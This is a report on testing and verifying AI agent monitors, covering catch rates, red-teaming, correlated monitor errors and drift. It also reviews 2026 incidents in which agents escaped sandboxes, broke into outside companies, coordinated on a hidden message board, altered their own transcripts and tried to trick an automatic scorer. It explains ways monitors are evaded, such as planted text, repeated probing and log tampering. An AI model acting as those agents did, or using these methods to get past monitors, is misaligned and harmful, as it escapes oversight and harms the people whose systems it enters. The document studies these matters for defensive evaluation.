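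Both experiments give a reason to show the analyst the command, the user's request and the affected files before the monitor's verdict, although neither involved security alerts. Analysts may want to see such evidence anyway. Those in Banstola and colleagues' study used the assistant on three tickets in the four weeks before it began attaching screenshots from the systems it had consulted, and on 105 in the two months after.

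A firm can test its own reviewers with a trial like the one in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025). In that trial, 167 security analysts each sorted 25 emails, some of them with an AI agent's verdicts on display. The researchers had changed some verdicts on malicious emails to "non-malicious" and added a plausible justification. The product normally closes emails it judges non-malicious without showing them to anyone, so no analyst could correct such a mistake.

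### From the action to the response

For a monitor that only raises alerts, three things have to go right before anyone stops a harmful action. The action has to reach the monitor, the monitor has to flag it, and the reviewer has to respond correctly, soon enough to matter. Take the 98% coverage from the earlier comparison of records, a catch rate of 83%, and reviewers who handle 90% of real alarms correctly. That last figure is an assumption, and probably a generous one. Then

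share of harm stopped = 0.98 × 0.83 × 0.90 ≈ 73%.

Of the firm's 20 harmful actions a day, between five and six get through. On average, 0.4 never reach the monitor, the monitor fails to flag 3.3, and reviewers mishandle the other 1.6.

Each factor has to be a share of what the previous step passed on. If the firm's test of the monitor already counts unrecorded actions as misses, multiplying by coverage would count them twice. The 98% also has to apply to harmful actions in particular.

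When a monitor blocks a harmful action, the action stays blocked unless a reviewer wrongly releases it, so the share of harmful actions stopped could be as high as 0.98 × 0.83, or 81%.

The three factors also affect one another. With the fast stage alone, the catch rate rises to about 93%, and the share of harm stopped would rise to 82% if reviewers stayed as accurate as before. But reviewers would have 20 times as many alerts to read, and if they handled fewer than 80% of the real alarms correctly, the firm would stop less harm than it did with the stricter threshold.

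## Testing whether the monitor can be manipulated

The estimate that the example firm stops 73% of its harmful actions assumes that nobody chose those actions to get past the monitor, but an attacker would. If a monitor misses 17% of harmful actions on average, an attacker can search for one that it misses and repeat it, so the 17% rate applies to little more than the attacker's first attempt.

Attacks developed for a particular model can succeed far more often than existing ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, is from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, and describes prompt injection tests on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on others,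 where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. These percentages don't carry over to current monitors, because the model is now old and was tested as an agent rather than a monitor. But a monitor tested only against known attacks could likewise look much safer than it is.

Attackers can also keep trying. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80%. If every attempt had carried an independent 57% chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some must have hardly ever worked. Among the five tasks, getting the agent to run a malicious script usually worked, while stealing a large amount of data rarely did but would have caused serious harm.

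Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes success rates for prompt injection attacks on newer models. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. The rate for Opus 5 on the first attempt was 0.2%, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

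### Where manipulation comes from

Outsiders can plant text in files, emails, web pages or other material the monitor reads. Testers should try planting text in every input that an outsider can write to, even if the monitor is a classifier that never sees tool results, because it still reads other inputs.

An agent's account of what it is doing can influence the monitor, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands the user hadn't approved. They also watch for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer. The software stops a session after repeated refusals, which matters because each refusal gives the agent some information about what the reviewer will accept.

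A monitor can correctly judge everything it reads and still fail if somebody has altered the records or the settings. According to Anthropic, auto mode's default rules block an agent from turning off logging or changing its own permissions. These rules apply only to the agent, so they don't stop an administrator, or an intruder using an administrator's account, from doing the same.

Operators can also undermine a test by tuning the monitor to the test cases, often without meaning to. A team that needs a good score to launch a product has an extra reason not to check whether an improvement carries over to new cases.

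### How to run the test

The assessment should start with a written description of what the attacker wants, what they can change, what they know about the monitor and how many attempts they get. An attacker who can plant text but never sees the monitor's verdict is much weaker than one who can practise on a copy of it. For widely sold products, it is safest to assume the attacker has a copy. OpenAI publishes Auto-review's source code, and Claude Code prints its classifier's default rules for any user.

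The testers then need two sets of attacks. They share one with the monitor's builders, who use it to find and fix weaknesses, and keep the other private for testing. If the monitor improves only on the shared set, the builders have probably just patched those particular examples. It also helps to hold back some tasks when developing attacks. CAISI developed its attacks on one group of tasks and measured them on another, which showed that the attacks didn't depend on the details of the first group.

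The testers should also be free to adapt their attacks to the monitor's responses, within a stated limit on time or attempts. The result then depends on the testers' skill, so it is hard to compare two monitors that different teams have attacked. A fixed set of attacks allows a fairer comparison but becomes less informative as builders learn to defend against it. An operator can reasonably use a fixed set to compare versions of a monitor, and adaptive testers to find out how the current version fails.

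With enough effort, testers will usually find an attack that works. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to take control of agents running on 13 leading models. (Red-teaming means playing the attacker to find weaknesses.) They succeeded at least once against every model, so the models could be distinguished by the number of successful attacks, which varied sharply, but not by whether any attack had succeeded.

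Before the test starts, the testers and the operator have to agree on what counts as catching an attack. Suppose an agent writes a dangerous script and the monitor blocks it only when the agent tries to run it. The monitor has prevented the harm, but scoring each action separately would count the writing of the script as a miss. OpenAI reported a score of 96.1% for Auto-review on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a benchmark for monitors. That score treats a session as caught if Auto-review would have rejected any action in it, which overstates the protection if the rejection comes after the damage.

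After the builders make their fixes, the testers run the held-out attacks again. They also report the fixes' side effects, including any attacks that the monitor used to catch and now misses, and any increase in false alarms, delay or computation. For example, if a fix raised auto mode's false alarm rate from 0.4% to 0.6%, the firm with 100,000 actions a day would get about 200 more false alarms a day. If the builders have learned the details of the held-out attacks, the testers will need new ones for the next round.

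### Apollo Research's test of auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, followed much of this procedure in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode would block them. The attacks covered broad failures, data theft and threats related to AI safety. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) says the pilot also used dynamic testing and fixed benchmarks such as MonitoringBench. Apollo's account gives no results, so the figures below come from Anthropic, which commissioned and published the test.

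Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo retested it on held-out attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Auto mode caught about half of the held-out attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

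These figures fit together reasonably well. If auto mode had originally missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new miss rate on them would be

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%.

Rounding could explain the difference from 7%. But the 7% also includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the rate on unseen attacks may well be a little higher.

The held-out result is good evidence that the fixes did more than patch the examples Apollo had shared. It is weaker evidence about attacks of a different kind, since the same testers produced both sets. Anthropic doesn't report how the fixes affected false alarms, which an operator would want to know. Any increase may be small, because giving a monitor better information can reduce its misses without making it block more harmless work, which a stricter threshold usually can't do.

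Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. But the miss rate in ordinary use could still be higher than 7%. In Anthropic's earlier test, which involved no attacks, auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions, possibly because a well-meant mistake looks more like something the user asked for.

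### Trajectory Labs' test of complete systems

Anthropic also commissioned and published a prompt injection test by another company, Trajectory Labs. The test compared Claude Code and Codex in 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, each run ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

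| Agent's model | Successful attacks with the monitor | Successful attacks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% in auto mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% with Auto-review | 19.03% |

The result for the Claude models is impressive, but it provides very little information about auto mode because the agents themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. The average of 0.09% corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts, assuming it covers the same three models. Auto mode therefore had only about two successful attacks to prevent, and the fall from two to none could be chance. To measure the monitor separately, the testers would have to start from actions an agent has already been persuaded to take, as Apollo did by inserting attacks into the record.

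The test is more informative about Auto-review, because GPT-5.6 Sol left more attacks for it to stop. Auto-review reduced the number of successful attacks from 137 to 42, or by about 69%. In OpenAI's own earlier tests, by contrast, it refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases involving malicious code, stolen secrets or uploads to outside addresses, and 90.2% when the tests included other categories such as deletions.

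Those percentages describe the reviewer's decisions on cases it was given. Trajectory Labs measured whether attacks got through the whole system, including any harmful actions that never triggered a review. The gap between the results gives a buyer a reason to ask for a result on the whole system, but it doesn't show that OpenAI tuned its reviewer to its own test, because the versions and the types of attack also differed.

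The source of the attacks complicates the comparison between the two companies. The testers had optimised them on Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models they reported on. In the competition, CAISI found that attacks developed against robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. If the newer Claude models are more robust than Opus 4.7, their good results are less surprising, even though one might expect attacks developed on one Claude model to work best against others, putting Anthropic at a disadvantage. None of the attacks was designed specifically for auto mode or Auto-review.

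Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for every agent, so the test did not include the safeguards in the companies' own browser products. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test, shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% may no longer apply.

### What zero successes can establish

The rule that a perfect result in n cases still allows a failure rate of about 3/n follows from a short calculation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

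p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

For 720 independent attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and an attack that fails once will probably fail again in the same scenario. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same result, there would be only 72 independent results, and the bound would be about 4%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. A standard formula gives the number of independent results that n attempts are worth, when each scenario has k runs with a correlation of ρ between them:

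effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, 720 attempts at ten runs per scenario are equivalent to about 131 independent attempts, which puts an upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate. But a test with no successes can't show how strong the correlation is, because all the results are the same. It is safer to count only the 72 scenarios and accept a bound of 4%. Testing three Claude models adds little independent evidence, since all three faced the same scenarios.

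NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The 0.4% bound can apply to the test itself, as an average over these 72 scenarios. A firm deciding whether to rely on the product needs to know how accurate it is on the wider population, because the firm's agents will encounter other web pages and files.

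Repeated runs still help testers find attacks that work only some of the time. If an attack works one time in ten, ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing it. But to justify an upper bound of 1% on the attack success rate, a tester would need about 300 different scenarios without a successful attack, however many times they ran each one.

A test does not cover new kinds of attack, however many scenarios it includes. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim to have found an attack that works against auto mode 80% of the time. Even if the claim is right, the 4% bound could still be correct, because it applies only to attacks from the same population as the test scenarios.

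### Two monitors that miss the same things

A firm could add a second monitor and block an action if either one objects. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, they both miss only 1%. If the same features of an action mislead both of them, the benefit is smaller. For miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors,

share both miss = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

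If two monitors each have a miss rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the rate at which both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The second monitor then catches 45% of what the first one misses, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for today's best models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if the errors were independent.

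Adding more judges of the same kind helps little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between them. The formula for repeated runs, applied to judges, makes these nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would be expected.

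Buying the second monitor from another company may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. In Hossain and colleagues' newer tests, leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. A different type of program isn't necessarily independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated with those of decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge.

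Hossain and colleagues found much more independence between leading models and small models with published weights, with a correlation of only 0.07. This makes a weaker second monitor surprisingly useful. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If the second is a small model that misses 30%, both miss about 4.0%. If the second is another leading model that misses 10% and has a correlation of 0.42, both miss about 4.8%. But the small model would probably raise more false alarms, each of which would block an action or go to an analyst.

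None of these studies tested monitors on harmful actions by agents, so a firm should measure the correlation between its own monitors' errors. It can run both monitors on the same labelled cases and count the harmful actions that both miss. If each monitor misses 20 of 200 harmful actions, about two shared misses would suggest independent errors, and about 11 would correspond to a correlation of 0.5. The cases should include attacks as well as ordinary mistakes, because an adversary who knows about both monitors will look for actions that get past both, and the correlation may therefore be higher under attack.

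### When a model judges its own work

An agent and a monitor that run on the same model are the extreme case of a shared blind spot. If the model fails to detect that a command deletes shared data, it may issue the command as the agent and approve it as the monitor.

A model can also be too lenient about an action because it has just taken that action itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same action either in a new conversation or in a follow-up to a conversation where the action appeared as the model's own earlier output. Models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct in the second case.

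In a coding test, a model judged its own code less accurately in the conversation where it wrote the code than in a new one. The AUROC for separating correct from incorrect code was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model had written the code in the previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction. Letting models reason more didn't consistently reduce the bias.

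Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference by itself. The bias appeared mainly when the conversation presented the work as the model's own earlier turn, and it was strongest when the model really had produced that work. When Khullar and colleagues used code from another model but kept the follow-up format, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A builder who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples could therefore get an excellent score and then find that the monitor performs much worse once deployed. The test has to include actions that the same model has just taken, in the format that the product uses.

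Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and models that are now mostly old, so the size of the effect in a long session with a current agent is uncertain. The operator can remove most of the leniency by copying the record into a new conversation and having the monitor judge it there. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse the computation from the agent's session.

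Auto mode and Auto-review both make the decision in a separate call to a model, which should largely avoid this bias. But when Anthropic and OpenAI described these monitors in spring 2026, auto mode ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Auto-review on GPT-5.4 Thinking, each from its maker's own model family. A separate call doesn't give the monitor any knowledge that the agent's model lacks. A firm that uses related models for both jobs should therefore collect the harmful actions its agents have attempted and check how many the monitor catches, because those are the cases where both models are most likely to miss the harm.

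## Checking the monitor in service and learning from incidents

A test result describes how one version of a monitor performed on the records of particular agents. Once the monitor is in use, the agents, the tools, the logs and the monitor's own model all change, often because of decisions by people who weren't thinking about monitoring. Rao and colleagues therefore call for repeated testing after deployment. They list detecting drift, a gradual change in how a system behaves, as one of the field's challenges, and how often to monitor as one of its open questions.

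### Why a tested monitor gets worse

A new agent model can fail in ways that the old one didn't. According to OpenAI, its earlier models stopped when a sandbox blocked them, while its long-running model often kept looking for a way out. A monitor tested on the earlier models' sessions would have had few escape attempts to judge, so its miss rate would be weak evidence of how well it can monitor the new model.

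The monitor can also change when the provider replaces its underlying model. The same prompt and threshold may then flag twice as many actions, or half as many. A firm should treat the updated monitor as a new one and repeat its tests before switching. It can only do that if the provider announces updates or lets customers stay on a fixed version.

Rules that exempt some tools from monitoring can wrongly exempt tools added later. Suppose a firm exempts every tool whose name begins with "get" because those tools only read data. If a developer then adds a tool called `get_refund` that pays money out, the monitor will not check those payments.

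Broken logging is easy to overlook because it makes the monitor look better. When an expired password or a renamed field cuts off an agent's records, analysts get fewer false alarms and may welcome the drop. In its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. No single change looks like a reason to retest the monitor, so the firm using the monitor needs to test it on a schedule.

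### Planting harmless test cases

An operator can check whether the monitor still works by regularly planting actions that look harmful but aren't. For example, a tester could have an agent upload invented customer records to a server that looks external but belongs to the firm. The monitor should flag a leak, though no real data leaves the firm. The tester keeps a list of the planted cases so that nobody shuts down a real system because of one, and hides the list from the analysts until they have responded.

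Suppose the firm plants 50 cases a month and expects a miss rate of 17%. If all of them reach the monitor,

expected catches = 50 × 0.83 = 41.5

standard deviation = √(50 × 0.83 × 0.17) ≈ 2.7.

The monitor should catch 41 or 42 cases in a typical month, and between 36 and 47 in nearly every month. Catching only 33 is about three standard deviations below the average. An unchanged monitor would catch so few in only about one month in 370, so the firm should investigate.

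This assumes that the 17% miss rate applies to these cases, but Anthropic measured it on 52 actions of a different kind. If the monitor had always missed 30% of the planted cases, it would catch 35 in an average month, and catching 33 would not be unusual. The firm should therefore base the expected number on the results of its own first few months of planting cases.

Fifty planted cases a month will reveal only large changes. If the miss rate rose from 17% to 25%, the monitor would catch 33 or fewer of the 50 in only about one month in ten. Six months of results would make the change clear, with about 75 misses in 300 cases instead of 51, but the firm would have relied on a worse monitor all that time. A firm that can generate varied cases automatically should plant more than 50 a month.

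Planting the cases where the agents act, instead of feeding them straight into the monitor, helps because it also tests the logging and the analysts. At the example firm's rates, about 49 of the 50 cases should reach the monitor (98%), about 41 of those should raise an alarm (83%), and analysts should handle about 37 of those alarms correctly (90%). If only 33 cases raise an alarm, the firm should first check how many reached the monitor. If 40 did, the monitor caught its usual share and the fault is in the logging.

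The test cases also need to vary. Rao and colleagues cite evidence that models can sometimes detect when they are being evaluated. A monitor tested on the same invented customers every month might recognise them and keep scoring well while missing real leaks.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began adding automated probers, which regularly test whether its controls work, and tripwires. A tripwire might be a fake password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. If an agent uses the password and the monitor raises no alarm, the operator has found a real miss without labeling any data.

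### Raising an alarm when records stop

Planted cases test the logging only for the agents and machines that the testers use. For all the others, the operator needs an alarm that goes off when records stop arriving. How long to wait before raising it depends on how busy the agent is. If an agent produces λ records an hour on average, and they arrive independently, the chance of seeing none for t hours is

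e^(−λt).

For an agent that averages 100 records an hour, this chance falls to 0.1% after about four minutes. For one that averages two an hour, the same drop takes about three and a half hours. Real agents work in bursts, so even these waits would produce many false alarms. A better method is a heartbeat, a short message that the recorder sends every minute, even when the agent is idle.

A heartbeat shows that the recorder is running, but the records may still be incomplete. For example, an update might stop the recorder from logging the arguments of tool calls. The monitor would then receive as many records as before, but they wouldn't show what any command did. The operator should also set an alarm on the share of records with empty fields, and regularly compare the agents' records with an outside record. The alarms should run on a separate system from the logs, or one fault could stop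 both.

### Rereading sessions that raised no alarm

Real misses are among the actions that the monitor passed, but it passes too many for random checks to find them reliably. The example firm's monitor passes about 99,600 actions a day, of which about 3.4 are harmful. Someone who rereads 500 passed actions at random has less than a 2% chance of finding a miss.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a more productive search. In these evaluations, Claude models try to break into simulated systems. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. A random 1% sample would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99⁶).

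Anthropic began the review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It looked for evidence that a model had reached the internet, which is more specific than harm in general and much easier to search for. An operator could run a similar review every month with a different question, such as whether any agent used someone else's account. The model doing the review should be different from the monitor, since the same model would probably repeat its own mistakes.

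Even a complete rereading can miss an incident. Anthropic has since reported a fourth, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If that run was among the 141,006 runs reviewed, the review missed it.

### Replaying past incidents

Once a firm finds a harmful action that its monitor missed, it can test every later version of the monitor on that case. The easier way is to give the new monitor the stored record and see whether it flags the action. The old and new monitors then judge the same text, but the record doesn't show what the agent would have done if the action had been blocked. To learn that, the firm has to rebuild the situation and run the agent again.

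In July 2026, OpenAI reported how it had tested the trajectory monitor for its long-running model before restoring access to the model. It rebuilt a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low-severity. This is evidence that the monitor improved on known failures, but OpenAI didn't publish any rates or the number of situations, so readers can't calculate a miss rate.

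The reruns also differed from the original sessions, partly by chance and partly because OpenAI couldn't recreate the situations exactly. If the model happened not to misbehave in a rerun, there was nothing for the monitor to catch.

The severity ratings are open to question too. In one "low-severity" miss, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model explored machines it had no good reason to enter and tried unsuccessfully to get into some belonging to other employees. It was partly luck that these cases did little damage. A firm that wants to know how well its monitor works should rate a miss by the damage the action could have done.

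OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to the model several weeks earlier. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI might also have missed any circumvention that the monitor missed. The statement also covers only that deployment. On July 20, the day OpenAI published it, its staff found evidence that agents in its research environment had been involved in the Hugging Face intrusion.

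### Four cases from 2026

The table compares how long companies took to learn what their agents had done. It draws on the reports by OpenAI and Anthropic and on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside study of the Hugging Face case by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Google entries come from press reports, including Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* and Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test*.

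| What the agents did | Date | Who noticed first | Detection lag | Records | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took over an internal OpenAI software server | From June 26 | OpenAI's security tool, on June 27 | One day to the first alert; nine days to finding the takeover | Security alerts; the server's files and settings | OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server |
| Broke into Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, which cut off access by July 13 | Nine days for OpenAI; under three for Hugging Face | Agents' transcripts and messages; Hugging Face's logs | OpenAI extended monitoring to training and evaluations, with round-the-clock paging |
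| Entered three organisations (Anthropic's Claude) | From April | Anthropic, on July 24 | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest cases | Transcripts of the runs | Anthropic is expanding transcript monitoring and checks on its suppliers |
| Entered three companies (Google's Gemini) | May | Irregular, the testing firm, which told Google in late July | About 7 to 13 weeks for Google | Not public | Irregular changed its testing processes |

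The lags are measured to the point when the company responsible for the agents learned what had happened, which can be long before the public found out. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21, one day after finding the connection. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after finding its incidents and published its account three days after that.

Google waited at least seven weeks to confirm the Gemini incidents publicly, doing so on September 18 after a report in the Wall Street Journal. It said that Gemini had stopped each time it identified the target as real, and that the intrusions had caused no damage. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google had made sure the three companies knew. Measuring Google's detection lag by the date of its announcement would give about four months, which overstates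 the lag.

Anthropic's cases show how little an operator can rely on victims to notice an incident. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by July 30 had detected the activity. In one of the three incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, whose security system removed it after about an hour. But Anthropic learned of this only through its own review, months after the earliest incident. It had the transcripts all along, and acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

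The long lags are evidence of gaps in coverage. Anthropic ran these evaluations without the monitoring it uses for released models. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding work, not on research evaluations. Both companies say the safeguards on their released products would have flagged or blocked the behaviour. That is plausible, but the incidents didn't test this directly because those safeguards weren't running.

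No one can calculate from such cases how often monitors succeed either, because when a monitor stops an agent, there is usually no victim and no public report. To estimate a success rate, an outsider would need the total number of harmful attempts, including blocked ones.

The cases aren't independent either. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that incidents at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, like Google's, occurred in tests with Irregular. Anthropic looked for its incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one. A company that has reported no incidents may have had none or may not have looked for them.

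### Correct alerts without a response

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own timeline shows that the alarms often worked and the response didn't:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
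- On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced this to a cybersecurity evaluation and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
- On July 5, after the agents had overloaded the internal software server, responders discovered the takeover. They shut the server down and fixed the weaknesses they had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't grasp the significance of the message board.
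- On July 7, the evaluations resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

A lower miss rate wouldn't have changed the decision on June 27, because the responders already had a correct alert. They treated it as an odd event inside a test, and the default was to let the test continue.

OpenAI has since reversed that default for serious alerts from its monitors of agents' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the teams it pages can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers.

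On July 19, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. At 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets. If OpenAI had met its new targets for that alert, it would have paused the agents by about 13:03, before they read the secrets. But a rule that stops work whenever there is doubt is practical only for rare alerts. A firm with 417 alerts a day, nearly all of them false, would have to reserve it for the most serious kind.

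OpenAI also says that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. However, OpenAI gives no false alarm rate, and it made the claim after learning exactly what these agents had done. METR didn't check the claim because its investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards. And a page on July 10 would have helped only if the person who received it had decided differently from the staff on call on June 27.

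### What METR found in the records

METR's investigators, who spent six days working on OpenAI's premises, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part, although they recognised that it was outside their task. A monitor that reads each session separately can catch an agent that writes that it is going outside its task, but it may not detect that hundreds of others are working on the same plan.

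OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. An operator who accepts only OpenAI's account might guard the answer files and leave the scorer unprotected.

The records had gaps. To measure them, METR took 100 random messages from the board and searched its set of about 1,300 transcripts for the actions that produced them. It estimates that the agents in this set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it. Some transcripts were missing short stretches or ended early. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the order of events.

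In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the agents had altered part of the record, for instance by making it show a different command from the one that ran. METR found only small, obvious experiments, but it can't rule out subtler changes that it missed. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs or different periods. An unaltered log can also mislead if it records a false result that a compromised tool returned. To catch this, an operator needs a second record from outside the agent's environment.

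Most transcripts were too long for people to read, often millions of tokens, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. One agent missed a large part of the data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

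The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description, and the AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR's readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the readers misled it deliberately.

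METR thinks a person with enough time would have made far fewer of these errors, but people couldn't have read the material in the time available. METR had some ways to check the AI readers. For example, its search for altered transcripts missed an agent that the investigators already knew had altered its transcript, so they could tell that 96 was probably too low. Any operator who uses AI to investigate an incident can include a few events that people have already confirmed and check whether the AI finds them.

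## What an outside verifier has to establish

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the safeguards on their released products would have stopped the agents that broke into other companies. A customer or regulator can't tell whether this is true from the statement alone. They need an outside verifier, a person or body independent of the operator who checks claims about a monitor. Before collecting evidence, the verifier has to turn a general assurance such as "we monitor our agents" into claims specific enough to be proved wrong.

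### Five claims and the evidence for each

A firm that runs agents might make these five claims to a customer:

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Access the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads at least 99% of agent sessions | A random sample from a list that doesn't come from the operator, with each session matched to a verdict | Billing, gateway or network records, and the monitor's stored verdicts |
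| It misses 17% of harmful actions and flags 0.4% of harmless ones | Its verdicts on held-out cases that the verifier chose and labelled, and on a labelled sample of ordinary traffic | A way to submit cases to the version in service, and some real records |
| Attackers rarely get a harmful action past it | Attacks by skilled testers who can adapt to its responses, and a retest after any fixes | The same, plus the monitor's instructions and settings, and enough time to study them |
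| Someone responds to every serious alert within 30 minutes | The times of alerts and responses, including responses to planted cases that the analysts didn't expect | Alert and paging records, and permission to plant cases |
| The firm retests the monitor after every change and tells its customers | The history of changes, compared with the dates of tests and notices | Change records for the model, instructions, threshold, exemptions and logging |

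The claim about changes determines how long evidence for the other four stays useful. The agreement between operator and customer should list the changes that require notice, because the operator may not consider a new exemption for one tool a change to the monitor.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A summary report commits the operator to its claims, and readers can check whether its figures agree with one another. But the operator decides what goes into it. In a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 employees surveyed believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that five of the 16 had at first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR took the fuller count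 from another Anthropic document. Someone who read only the risk report would have thought the staff had agreed from the start.

Internal documents can show what the rules were on a given date and who approved an exception, but they are weaker evidence of what people did. A verifier couldn't have learned from a written procedure for serious alerts that OpenAI's on-call staff would let an evaluation continue after a correct alarm in June 2026. Documents that staff wrote before anyone planned an audit are usually more informative than those they wrote for the audit.

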